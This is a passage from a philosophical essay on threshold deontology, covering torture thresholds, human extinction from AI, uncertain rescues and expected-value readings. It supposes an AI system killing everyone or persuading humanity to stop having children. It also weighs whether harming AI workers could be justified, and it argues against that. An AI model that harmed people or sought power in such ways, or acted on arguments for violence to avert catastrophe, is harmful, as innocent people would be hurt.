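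Ellis's own solution is to treat morality like law. Legislators deciding when a killing is permissible would use the purpose of the law to find a reasonable range for the threshold, then pick a point within it, much as they pick a speed limit. Their choice of point would be harmlessly arbitrary. This is the only one of these proposals that explains where the range comes from. But it makes torture wrong because of the purpose of the rule against it, not simply because of what torture is. Many deontologists would think this gives up the view they wanted to defend.

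How much the objection matters depends on the size of the threat. If an act would certainly save a whole country, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 900 lives or 2,000. The exact threshold matters when the stakes are close to it, or when the threat is huge but the act has only a slim chance of helping.

### One life short

Larry Alexander raises other objections about what happens close to the threshold. Cook discusses three of Alexander's cases, in which the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives.

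In one of them, a bomb threatens 99 hostages, so the police may not torture the terrorist's mother. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away that the blast might injure him but would not kill him. The police trick him into moving closer. Now 100 people are about to die, so the police torture the mother, the terrorist gives in, and everyone survives. The police seem to have wronged the man in the wheelchair, yet they probably left him better off, since he is no longer at risk of injury.

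Cook answers that tricking the man was itself wrong, because the police used him as a means to torturing somebody else. Saving 100 lives is only just enough to justify the torture, so it can't justify a second wrong. Cook thinks saving a million lives could justify both. This explains why the police should not have moved the man, but not what an honest officer should do if she finds him already beside the bomb. She did not trick anyone, and 100 people will die unless she tortures the mother. If she may do it, her dishonest colleagues' trick has worked. If people whom the police have endangered on purpose do not count towards the threshold, she must let the man die, although he is as innocent as the other 99.

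In another case, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his mother on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, even though they would then have tortured a woman to save one person. Cook replies that they should carry on, because the torture as a whole will save 100 people, and this justifies it. Cook accepts that if the terrorist stops talking after the fiftieth hostage, the torture was never permissible.

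That reply is consistent, but it means that the police cannot know whether they are acting rightly until the torture is over. It also means that they may continue torturing the mother to save only the last hostage, although they would never have been permitted to start for one hostage. The alternative, counting only the people still in danger, would require the police to stop almost as soon as they begin.

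In the third case, saving 100 lives justifies torturing one person but not two. The police are unsure whether torturing one will be enough, so they torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister together. Larry Alexander asks which of the two the police have wronged. Cook answers that they have wronged neither in particular. If torturing one would have been enough, the police have committed one wrong too many, an impersonal wrong that does not belong to either victim.

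This concedes too much, because one attraction of deontology is that it explains why particular victims have a complaint of their own. Here two people have been tortured, and on this view neither has one. It would be better to say the police wronged both of them by carrying out a plan that the threshold ruled out. Each can complain about that plan, even though torturing one of them might have been permissible under a different plan.

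A vague threshold weakens some of these puzzles but does not remove them. Nobody can be exactly one life short of a boundary that has no exact position. But if 500 lives are clearly too few and 5,000 are clearly enough, someone who wants permission to torture still has a reason to put 4,500 more people in danger.

### Whether consequences take over

If large enough numbers always override a constraint, threshold deontologists may seem to have been consequentialists all along. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, has argued that a threshold must ultimately rest on comparing consequences, weighing how bad it would be to obey the constraint against how bad it would be to break it.

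Suppose a threshold deontologist will torture if and only if the harm averted is at least 1,000 times the harm done. A consequentialist would torture in the same cases if she counted each harm she does as 1,000 times worse than an equal harm she fails to prevent, and always aimed for the lowest weighted total.

Moore accepts that consequences are always relevant for a threshold deontologist, but denies that they determine what is right. To him, the wrongness of his own act is not just one more bad result to be weighed against similar acts by others that it would prevent. This is a fair reply, because the imaginary consequentialist is unusual. Consequentialists normally give everybody the same aim, so a torture counts equally whoever carries it out. Someone who gives special weight to what she does herself has already adopted the central idea of deontology. Moore is therefore not shown to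 be a consequentialist by the agreement in their verdicts, even though nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they do.

Threshold deontology is at greater risk of collapsing into consequentialism if the threshold is fixed and only consequences matter above it. Suppose a bomb threatens 1,001 people. Torturing the bomber's mother will save 1,000 of them, and torturing his father as well will save the last. Under a fixed threshold, the police could be justified in torturing the father to save one person, which the constraint was supposed to rule out. If the threshold were instead a multiple of the number of people tortured, torturing the father would have to save another 1,000 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an open problem for threshold deontology. The problem seems a good reason to reject a fixed threshold.

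The philosopher Saul Smilansky raises a different objection in a 2003 article. Suppose the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city is to punish an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing him might be right, but thinks nobody could decide to do it *as a deontologist*, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". He considers a person who sometimes puts constraints first and sometimes consequences a pluralist, someone who recognises more than one basic kind of moral consideration. He thinks calling her a moderate deontologist hides how divided ordinary morality is.

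Cook replies that constraints weigh far more than consequences. If it takes 50 lives to justify one murder, constraints have something like 50 times the weight. They settle nearly every choice people face, and consequences make a difference only in disasters. Even then, breaking a constraint remains wrong in some respect when it is right overall. Cook concedes that a view with low thresholds might really be pluralism. That fits awkwardly with his plan to let each culture's judgements set the thresholds, since they might come out low, and he admits he has no evidence that they would not. But this is mainly a dispute about a name, since Smilansky and Cook could agree in every case about whom the police may punish and still disagree about what to call their position.

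A deeper worry is that respect for persons, the usual basis of constraints, seems to leave no room for exceptions. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, argues that respect itself requires a threshold. In her main example, Janik discovers a plot to kill everyone from Washington to Boston with nuclear devices. To stop it, he must reach a detonator that the plotters have hidden inside an innocent bystander, and reaching it will kill the bystander. Respect for the bystander gives Janik a reason not to kill him. But the millions in danger are persons too, and Johnson thinks that respecting them means giving them a real place in his deliberations. They have no such place if no number of them could ever change his decision. She adds that the threshold is high because doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

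An absolutist can answer that the millions in danger do affect what Janik decides. He must warn them, try to evacuate the cities and look for any other way to disarm the devices, and he would have no such duties if nobody were in danger. But the danger to them cannot make it permissible to kill the bystander. Johnson would say that this is not enough when everything else has failed, and the disagreement then depends on whether one finds absolutism believable. Her account does show that a threshold can come from the same concern for persons as the constraint, so the view is at least coherent. It does not settle where the threshold lies, and for that she relies on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our judgements about cases and our principles until they fit.

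### What the victim is still owed

Larry Alexander objects that threshold deontologists treat people as resources for others once the numbers are high enough. On their view, for example, the police may use the bomber's mother if a thousand lives are at risk. Johnson replies that the constraint still applies to her above the threshold, and that this shows in how a decent person would feel about breaking it.

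Johnson compares two people who each save 10,000 lives on balance. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, does it by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik does it by killing one bystander to stop a bomb that would have killed 10,001 people. Claudia can be delighted with what she has done, but if Janik were delighted, we would think something was wrong with him. Johnson uses Stephen de Wijze's term "tragic-remorse" for what Janik should feel, a mixture of guilt, shame, pride and anguish. Unlike ordinary remorse, it does not include the thought that he should have acted otherwise. De Wijze and Cook would say that Janik has still done something wrong, whereas Johnson says that he has done nothing wrong but has compromised someone's dignity.

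Remorse does little for the victim, however. Cook holds that someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city should apologise or make amends to her, and Johnson agrees that reparations are often appropriate. Johnson would also expect Janik to honour the person he killed in some way. A torture victim who survives can receive medical care, money and a public statement that she did nothing to deserve the torture.

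If the police refuse to torture the mother and 999 people die, a number below the threshold, Cook's view implies that the police owe the families sympathy but no apology, because the bomber alone did wrong. If the police refuse when the numbers are high enough to make the torture a duty, the families can blame the police as well as the bomber.

The government has these duties to the victim even if no one knows exactly where the threshold lies, but it can fulfil them only if it is open about what it did. A government that denies having tortured an innocent woman cannot apologise to her, and it prevents anyone else from checking whether enough lives were at risk.

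## Whether human extinction would cross a threshold

Suppose that an AI system is certain to kill everyone on Earth next year unless somebody does something terrible to one innocent person, and that this act is certain to prevent the killing. About eight billion people are alive, so *H*, the harm averted, is about eight billion deaths. This case is a good starting point, though nobody has ever faced it, because its certainty lets us consider what the size of the danger alone can justify.

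### Eight billion deaths

The thresholds that philosophers have discussed for killing or torturing one person are far lower than the death toll of human extinction. Nagel suggested 50 lives, Portmore's illustration used 1,000, and Larry Alexander's examples went up to 2,000. Moore sets his threshold very high, but if anything would cross it, the death of everyone would. Brennan's restrictions on what belongs in *H* make no difference here, because all eight billion people stand to lose their lives.

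Many deontologists now hold a moderate view with no specific numerical threshold. As D'Alessandro (2024) describes it in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the reasons against harming someone are much stronger, but not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. Killing one person to save one is therefore wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable, and human extinction would kill about eight billion, 8,000 times as many.

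A person killed to prevent extinction would have died within the year anyway, unlike the surgeon's healthy patient, who would have lived for decades if the surgeon had left him alone. She can still object that someone used her, but it is harder for her to object that she lost her life for the sake of others, because she would otherwise have died with them. This reasoning is dangerous outside the imaginary case, because anyone who is sure that the world is ending can apply it to anybody.

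It is less clear how much harm preventing extinction could justify. If the threshold is 1,000 lives for each person tortured, averting eight billion deaths would justify torturing up to eight million people. If the threshold stays the same however many people are tortured, it sets no upper limit on their number. A threshold deontologist who finds these results unacceptable needs a threshold that rises faster than the number of victims, or a cap on the harm anyone may do for any reason.

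Absolutists about killing would still refuse to kill an innocent person to prevent human extinction, since they think no number of deaths could justify it. But they may be willing to break into a building to prevent extinction.

A less familiar group of deontologists would also refuse, because they deny that the number of people harmed matters morally. John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering does not add up across people, because each person who dies loses only her own life. D'Alessandro points out that, on this view, there is in general no more moral reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent one. If so, no number of lives could reach a threshold. Some philosophers sympathetic to Taurek would use a lottery weighted by group size to choose between rescuing a small group and a large one. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between preventing human extinction and preventing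 the loss of half the population, such a lottery would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

D'Alessandro asks whether AI systems that followed deontological principles would be safe, and he concludes that a system guided by Taurek's view would not be. This result also counts against the view as a guide for people. Partial aggregation, a more moderate position, avoids this problem. Its proponents deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death, but they do add deaths together, so they can agree that extinction is far worse than one killing.

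### What makes extinction bad

Philosophers fall into roughly three camps on whether and why extinction would be bad. Some think it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involved. On this view, killing everyone would be the largest possible massacre, but not a different kind of evil. Others think most of the loss would be the future happiness, science, art and friendship that extinction would prevent. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. A small third camp believes it would be better if humanity no longer existed. David Benatar, its best-known member, wants people to bring this about by choosing not to have children, and he condemns killing people to achieve it.

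All three camps therefore condemn an AI system that kills everyone, so the imaginary case doesn't depend on which is right. Their disagreement matters if nobody is killed. Suppose an AI system persuaded everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out peacefully over 120 years. The harm would be enormous if the lost future counts, but if only deaths and suffering count, there might be almost no harm to avert, and so no justification for overriding a constraint.

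Some deontological principles give little reason to prevent voluntary extinction. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who finds no obvious contractualist objection to such an extinction. He thinks it could still be a tragedy if a superhumanly persuasive machine had talked people into it, as some suicides are tragic even though the person chose to die.

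D'Alessandro also shows how the moderate view can count against saving humanity. Creating a person causes all the pains of her life as well as its pleasures. If harms are permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and an ordinary life does not contain dramatically more good than bad, then having children is wrong. Someone who accepted this argument would treat the billions of people born after a rescue as a reason against rescuing humanity. D'Alessandro suspects that most people would take such a conclusion as strong evidence against the principle behind it, and that response seems sensible.

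### Whether unborn people lower the bar

The people who could live in the future would vastly outnumber the present population in any calculation. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of work by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives a cautious estimate. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with at least ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, or 10<sup>14</sup>. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, because humanity might settle space or create digital minds.

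Counting future people makes no difference when extinction is certain, because eight billion deaths already meet the threshold. But it could change the answer when an act has only a tiny chance of helping. Suppose the threshold for killing someone is 1,000 lives saved in expectation. If only the living count, the killing would have to cut the probability of extinction by at least one in eight million. If 10<sup>24</sup> future people count equally, a cut of one in 10<sup>21</sup> would be enough. Nobody can rule out an effect that small for almost any act, so a constraint with this threshold would prohibit very few killings.

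Greaves and MacAskill (2021) do not draw that conclusion in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that even people who reject consequentialism should accept strong longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Their premise is that a person ought to choose one of the best available options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and there are no serious side constraints. They argue that choosing a career or deciding where to donate meets these conditions. Funding pandemic research, for example, does not require wronging anyone.

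An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* made a stronger claim, that constraints and personal prerogatives "tend to be outweighed" when the stakes are very high. The later version leaves serious constraints out of the argument. A footnote considers whether the long-term good could justify atrocities and gives two reasons to think it could not. First, something close to absolutism is much more plausible for the gravest constraints, or at least overriding them takes more than a good expected result. Second, there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. The paper's example is that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

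The point about alternatives is strong in practice, but it would not apply to someone who had no alternatives left. The other reason implies that expected value is not enough, but it does not specify what would be. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the published premise extremely modest because moderate deontologists already accept that even the most serious constraints can be overridden. They do, but they need not accept that future lives can override a constraint.

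In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes make constraints insignificant. He also questions whether a better far future creates duties of the relevant kind, because of the non-identity problem. Almost anything we do on a large scale affects which people will exist, by changing who meets whom and when they have children. If we choose badly, the people born later usually cannot say that we made them worse off, since they would not have been born otherwise. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism also conflicts with views that limit how far small benefits can add up, including in cases that involve risk.

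Greaves and MacAskill reply that objections like these prove too much. Each Briton who chose to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any particular person's prospects, yet some of them surely had a duty to fight. Most of the people climate change will harm are not yet born, and climate policy will affect which people are born, but governments plainly ought to act. These examples show that large stakes can require people to make sacrifices, but not that they permit us to sacrifice someone else. A man can have a duty to risk his own life in a war without being permitted to kill his neighbour for the same purpose.

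Extinction also creates a special difficulty for deontologists, who care about what we owe to particular people. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so it is hard to see how any of them could have a complaint. On person-affecting views, which count only effects on people who do or will exist, their absence is not a loss to anyone. These views still fully count the deaths of the eight billion people alive now.

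Floris (2026) takes a middle position in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. He argues that distant future people have rights now because they are "expected persons", or persons sufficiently likely to exist. On his view, if we waste money on trivial comforts instead of preventing the worst of climate change, we already wrong them, even if a later generation repairs the damage. He thinks their rights are less stringent than those of living people, other things being equal, but that some of their rights can still override some of ours. Their rights could therefore strengthen the case for taxing or regulating the living, but a right that protects someone's life would be much harder to override.

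The more certain someone is that AI will kill everyone, the less likely she must think it is that people will exist in a thousand years. Oddly, this view then implies that those future people should have weaker claims now. Floris's examples fit people who will inherit a damaged world better than people who may never be born.

For a threshold deontologist, then, it seems best not to count possible people toward the threshold in the same way as existing people in danger. Possible people may give us strong reasons to donate, to regulate and to make sacrifices ourselves. But if they could also justify harming an innocent person, the constraint against that harm would depend on guesses about how many people might someday live in other galaxies.

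### How likely people think extinction is

Extinction from AI is not certain, and informed people disagree widely about how likely it is. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, but existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

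Surveys produce lower figures than Yudkowsky's, and the figures depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it should not get the higher probability. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

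The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together over months of exchanging arguments. Both exercises took place before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

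Yudkowsky's figure is at least 250 times the median superforecaster's. Some of the gap comes from differences in definitions and dates, but most of it must be real disagreement. For extinction from all causes, Greaves and MacAskill cite a literature review and a survey of conference participants in which estimates range from about 1% to 50%.

### Why a disputed estimate is weaker ground

Suppose health officials want to confine a traveller for two weeks because 30% of the passengers on her flight have fallen ill. She can ask how many people they tested, whether the others sat near her and how often the test is wrong. If the answers are bad, she has a good case for going home. Now suppose someone wants to confine an AI engineer because he believes there is a 30% chance that her work will end the world. He has no earlier extinctions to count, so his figure summarises his judgement of many arguments.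 If she finds a mistake in one, he can give more weight to another and keep the 30%.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is little objective guidance for the key numbers in their argument, whereas charities that distribute bed nets against malaria have fairly hard evidence. They consider whether their numbers are too arbitrary to support a conclusion, and answer that some estimates can be unreasonable even when the right number is uncertain. To make spending on AI safety look worse than bed nets, one might assume that the expected future population is only 10<sup>14</sup>, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that each billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk. The spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They find this combination unreasonable, though they accept that the issue is contentious.

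Greaves and MacAskill also discuss an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Greaves and MacAskill call this preference irrational. They add that if an altruist does dislike such ambiguity, she should dislike it in the state of the world, not in the difference she makes. The world is already deeply uncertain, and preparing for pandemics need not make it more uncertain.

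That is a reasonable reply on behalf of a donor, who wastes her own money if her estimate is wrong. But the engineer suffers for somebody else's mistake. Anyone who overrides her rights owes her a justification that she could in principle examine, and a measured frequency provides this much better than a private conviction does. Also, when thousands of people make their own estimates, those who feel entitled to act will mostly be those with the highest figures, who are the most likely to have overestimated.

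The estimates still have some value. Governments are right to try to stop nuclear powers from destroying each other, even though nobody has measured how often that happens. A disputed estimate can be a good reason to require safety tests or delay a product, especially if a court or legislature can reverse the decision later. It is a much worse reason to do something irreversible to a person who has had no chance to dispute the estimate.

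### How people judge catastrophic dilemmas

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think the way threshold deontologists describe. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) asked why most people accept turning the trolley but not pushing the man off the footbridge. Other psychologists had attributed the difference to the emotional shock of pushing someone. In two experiments, Nichols and Mallon used less emotional versions of the dilemmas, in which only teacups were broken, and people's answers followed the same pattern. They concluded that rules, and not just emotions, shape these judgements.

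Participants in a third experiment judged separately whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered, two questions that researchers usually combine. In the catastrophic version of the dilemma, pushing one man in front of a train would prevent the release of a virus on board that could kill billions of people. Participants tended to say that pushing him broke a moral rule but was not wrong all things considered. A consequentialist who treats moral rules as rules of thumb would not need this distinction, and an absolutist would reject it. The distinction is close to Johnson's view that someone who rightly kills a bystander should still feel remorse.

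Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied the ratio of people killed to people saved. In one experiment, some participants had to answer while performing a demanding mental task, and in two others, some had to answer quickly. Earlier research had suggested that it takes effort to accept killing one person to save five, so distraction and haste should make people less willing to accept it. When one death would save 500 people instead, participants accepted the killing more often, and neither distraction nor time pressure made the usual difference. People therefore do not seem to need careful calculation to be swayed by large numbers. But 500 is far fewer than eight billion, and a finding about how easily people reach a judgement does not show whether the judgement is correct.

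How a choice is presented also affects moral judgment. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules and on their style of thinking. When they judged both available choices side by side, the total amount of harm influenced their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. This may help explain why an attack in the name of preventing extinction can look so different to the attacker and to the public. The attacker has spent months comparing one injury with the death of everyone, while most other people only read in the news that somebody has been injured.

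These studies offer some support for Cook's claim that threshold deontology matches common sense, but much less for acting on it, because the participants knew that the train was coming and that pushing the man would stop it. Their answers might have been very different if the stories had made both realistically uncertain.

The number of expected deaths that an act averts depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction from AI. Multiplying an estimate of that risk by the world's population gives only the total number of expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 30 million, far above any threshold that philosophers have suggested for harming one person, and 10% comes to 800 million. Someone who breaks into a laboratory would avert all 800 million only if the break-in reduced the risk from 10% to zero. It might reduce the risk very slightly, have no effect or increase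 the risk, and she cannot learn which from the 10% estimate.

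## A slim chance of averting catastrophe: the case of the skier

In philosophers' examples, the surgeon knows that one patient's organs will save five others, and the police know that torture will stop the ticking bomb. In practice, people have to act on chances. Someone who breaks the law or hurts somebody to reduce the danger from AI cannot know that it will help. She has to estimate how much her act would change the probability of catastrophe. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 5% and 95% could still agree that a particular break-in would change it by one in a million.

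Philosophers have discussed how moral constraints apply under uncertainty largely through a case that Smith and Jackson (2006) put to absolutists in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know they are there. Under your moral theory, you should kill a murderer to save his victims but must never kill an innocent person, even one who unknowingly endangers others. How sure must you be that the skier is a murderer before you may shoot?

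Some philosophers would reject that theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson thinks you may kill a wholly innocent person who will otherwise kill you, such as a man whom the wind has blown down a well towards you. Partly for this reason, Huemer (2010) prefers to discuss criminal trials in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent. Few people disagree with her as strongly as they might about the skier, but no court is ever completely certain that a defendant is guilty.

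### The absolutist's dilemma

If an absolutist forbade every act that carries any risk of killing an innocent person, nearly every act would be wrong, and courts could never punish anyone. You might kill a pedestrian while driving a friend to the airport, and almost anything else you do has some tiny chance of causing a death. The same problem arises if keeping promises is also an absolute duty, because whatever you do today might break a promise you have forgotten.

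She could instead apply the constraint only when it is certain that the act would kill an innocent person. The constraint would then hardly ever apply, because we are hardly ever certain of this. If the results were good enough, she would be permitted to shoot a skier who was 99% likely to be innocent.

The obvious compromise is a cut-off. Suppose you may shoot a skier to save ten people as long as the chance that he is innocent is below 10%. Now two skiers are coming down by different paths, and each is about to bury a different group of ten. Each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, so you may shoot each of them when you consider him alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. Smith and Jackson also imagine that you could kill both with one bullet. It would be very odd if you were allowed to shoot them with two bullets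 but not with one.

The cut-off is also arbitrary, in much the same way as the number of lives in a threshold. It is hard to see why 10% would be the right figure rather than 9% or 0.1%.

### Attempts to rescue the cut-off

Hawley's reply, *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), defended a version of the cut-off. Huemer considers one such defense, that the second shooting is wrong if you have already carried out the first. Your total risk of killing an innocent person must then stay below the cut-off, like a budget. This sounds reasonable for two skiers, but it would rule out a whole court system. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is under a thousandth of the cut-off, after millions of trials they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent. If each juror has her own budget instead, a juror who once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might need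 more evidence in her next trial than the juror beside her.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) gives a better answer. If constraints come from what each individual is entitled to object to, the cut-off should apply to each person separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of dying innocent, and no single person faces the combined 15% risk. You may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. The same reasoning explains why a court system can be acceptable even though it is sure to punish somebody innocent.

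But under this rule, spreading a risk over more people can make an act permissible. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier in a just war can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can also end it by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it, which will kill a million innocent people. If the cut-off is 10%, the rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines that driving to a shop to buy running shoes would release a virus virtually certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Nobody's risk is more than about one in seven billion, but surely you may not make the trip.

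Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that a cut-off need not be arbitrary. In his example, he has tickets to a game but dimly remembers promising to help a friend paint her house at the same time. Watching the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than anything on that scale, and breaking one is worse than anything on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised. If he paints, he has a 50% chance of the best possible result and otherwise gets 5. If he goes to the game, he has a 50% chance of 20 and otherwise gets the worst possible result. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Painting therefore *stochastically dominates* going to the game, and it is difficult to think of any reason to choose a dominated option. If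 the chance that he promised is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of giving him at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance.

This gives absolutists a principled cut-off of 50%, but that is far too lax for serious wrongs. Tarsney concedes that a judge should still worry about punishing an innocent person when the chance of innocence is 49%. He offers 50% as a minimum that leaves room for stricter rules. He also argues that shooting two skiers involves two choices, even if you use one bullet. But if the only available shot would kill both or neither, there is just one choice, and he accepts the strange result that you may then be forbidden to kill two people whom you would have been permitted to kill separately.

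Tarsney ends with an argument that threshold deontologists should find easier to accept than absolutists. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand strangers may each take such a risk, with different potential victims and different groups of ten. So one person may take all thousand risks over her life, or all at once, or by pressing a single button that imposes them together. The button will almost certainly kill somebody, and on average it will kill ten. It would be hard to explain why she may press it, but may not if she knows that exactly ten innocent people will die, or knows their names. So she may kill ten people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolutist must deny. A threshold deontologist who requires 1,000 lives saved for each killing can accept every step, because the original 1% risk already saves 1,000 lives per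 expected death and the ratio stays the same throughout.

### Whether risk is a matter of multiplication

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. Consequentialists multiply values by probabilities because they want to bring about as much value as possible. A deontologist who thinks lying is disrespectful isn't trying to produce as much respect as possible, so it is unclear what her multiplication would measure. For Tenenbaum, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional acts, and changing the risk can change the kind of act. Killing someone, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. These differences do not always follow the probabilities. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting would count as endangering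 him.

In cases like the skier's, Tenenbaum replaces the cut-off with knowledge. You may kill a culpable attacker if you know that he is one, and otherwise the ban on killing applies. If you know this about each skier, you may shoot both, because there are no probabilities to add up. But a similar problem returns in a long war. A soldier may know, each time he shoots, that his target is an enemy fighter, and also know that over several years he will probably make a mistake. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts can itself be a different kind of act. Setting up a court system, for example, is more than holding many trials, and it needs its own justification. But firing six revolvers at a woman, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is essentially the same as firing one revolver once with four chambers loaded.

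Tenenbaum's approach is vague about where one kind of act ends and another begins, but it describes violence over AI accurately. A person who injures an employee of an AI company doesn't know that this will save humanity. She does it in the *hope* of saving humanity, which is a different act from injuring someone when she could be sure of succeeding, even if she cares about the same thing in both cases.

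Huemer concludes instead that the problem is absolutism. If certainly breaking a constraint has some finite weight *W* against an act, then a chance *p* of breaking it can have weight *p* × *W*, as in Portmore's illustration. If killing an innocent person weighs as much as 1,000 lives, an 8% chance that the skier is innocent weighs as much as 80 lives. Only ten lives are at stake, so you may not shoot. With two skiers, the weight against shooting and the number of lives at stake both double, so the verdict stays the same and the paradox disappears. The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed such an approach in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he also thinks that ordinary expected-value theory needs substantial changes before deontologists can use it. For example, it requires people always to do what is best, whereas most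 deontologists think we may sometimes do less.

Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds a problem with giving constraints very large weights. Suppose you may not break a certain constraint even to save a million lives. Now you can save 10,000 people. You are nearly sure the constraint doesn't apply, but because a few morally sensitive people think it does, you give that a 1% chance. If breaking the constraint is worse than a million deaths, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than 10,000 deaths. You would have to let all 10,000 people die even though you are 99% sure the constraint doesn't apply. Multiplying by small probabilities can therefore make a constraint too strict as well as too weak.

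Absolutists can multiply stakes by probabilities without giving up their absolutism. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach shows that they can give consistent advice about risk if they limit how much good results can count against doing right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No rescue could then justify an act certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough rescue could justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. Critics find it odd that saving one person should count for less because someone else has already saved others. Lee-Stronach replies that the moral value of doing good depends partly on what you did to achieve it. For example, if you torture a child to make society happy, the happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture.

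### Two readings of a threshold

With the skier, you are unsure whether shooting him would wrong him. A person who attacks someone at an AI company may be sure that the attack would wrong her victim, because he has probably done nothing that would make him liable to be killed. But she is unsure whether the attack would do any good. The earlier condition for crossing a threshold, *H* ≥ *T*(*h*), does not cover her case, because it applies only to acts that are certain to avert the harm *H*.

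Let *q* be the difference the act makes, the amount by which it reduces the probability of the catastrophe. The simplest way to include *q* is to require that the *expected* number of lives saved reaches the threshold:

*q* × *H* ≥ *T*(*h*)

This is the expected-lives reading. It fits Huemer's way of weighing constraints, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it natural to model a 1,000-life threshold by counting a killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. On the other reading, the catastrophe itself must be large enough, and the act must also have a good enough chance of averting it:

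*H* ≥ *T*(*h*) and *q* ≥ *c*

Here *c* is a cut-off, as in the skier case, but for the chance of doing good instead of the chance of doing wrong. This is the likely-rescue reading. Suppose the threshold for killing one person is 1,000 lives and, purely for illustration, *c* is 50%:

| Chance of success | Lives saved if it works | Expected lives saved | Expected-lives reading | Likely-rescue reading |
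|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Permits | Permits |
| 60% | 1,200 | 720 | Forbids | Permits |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | Permits | Forbids |
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | Permits | Forbids |

Neither reading is always stricter. They disagree about the second row because the likely-rescue reading leaves out the 40% chance that the victim dies for nothing. A cautious threshold deontologist could require an act to pass both tests.

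### One chance in a million

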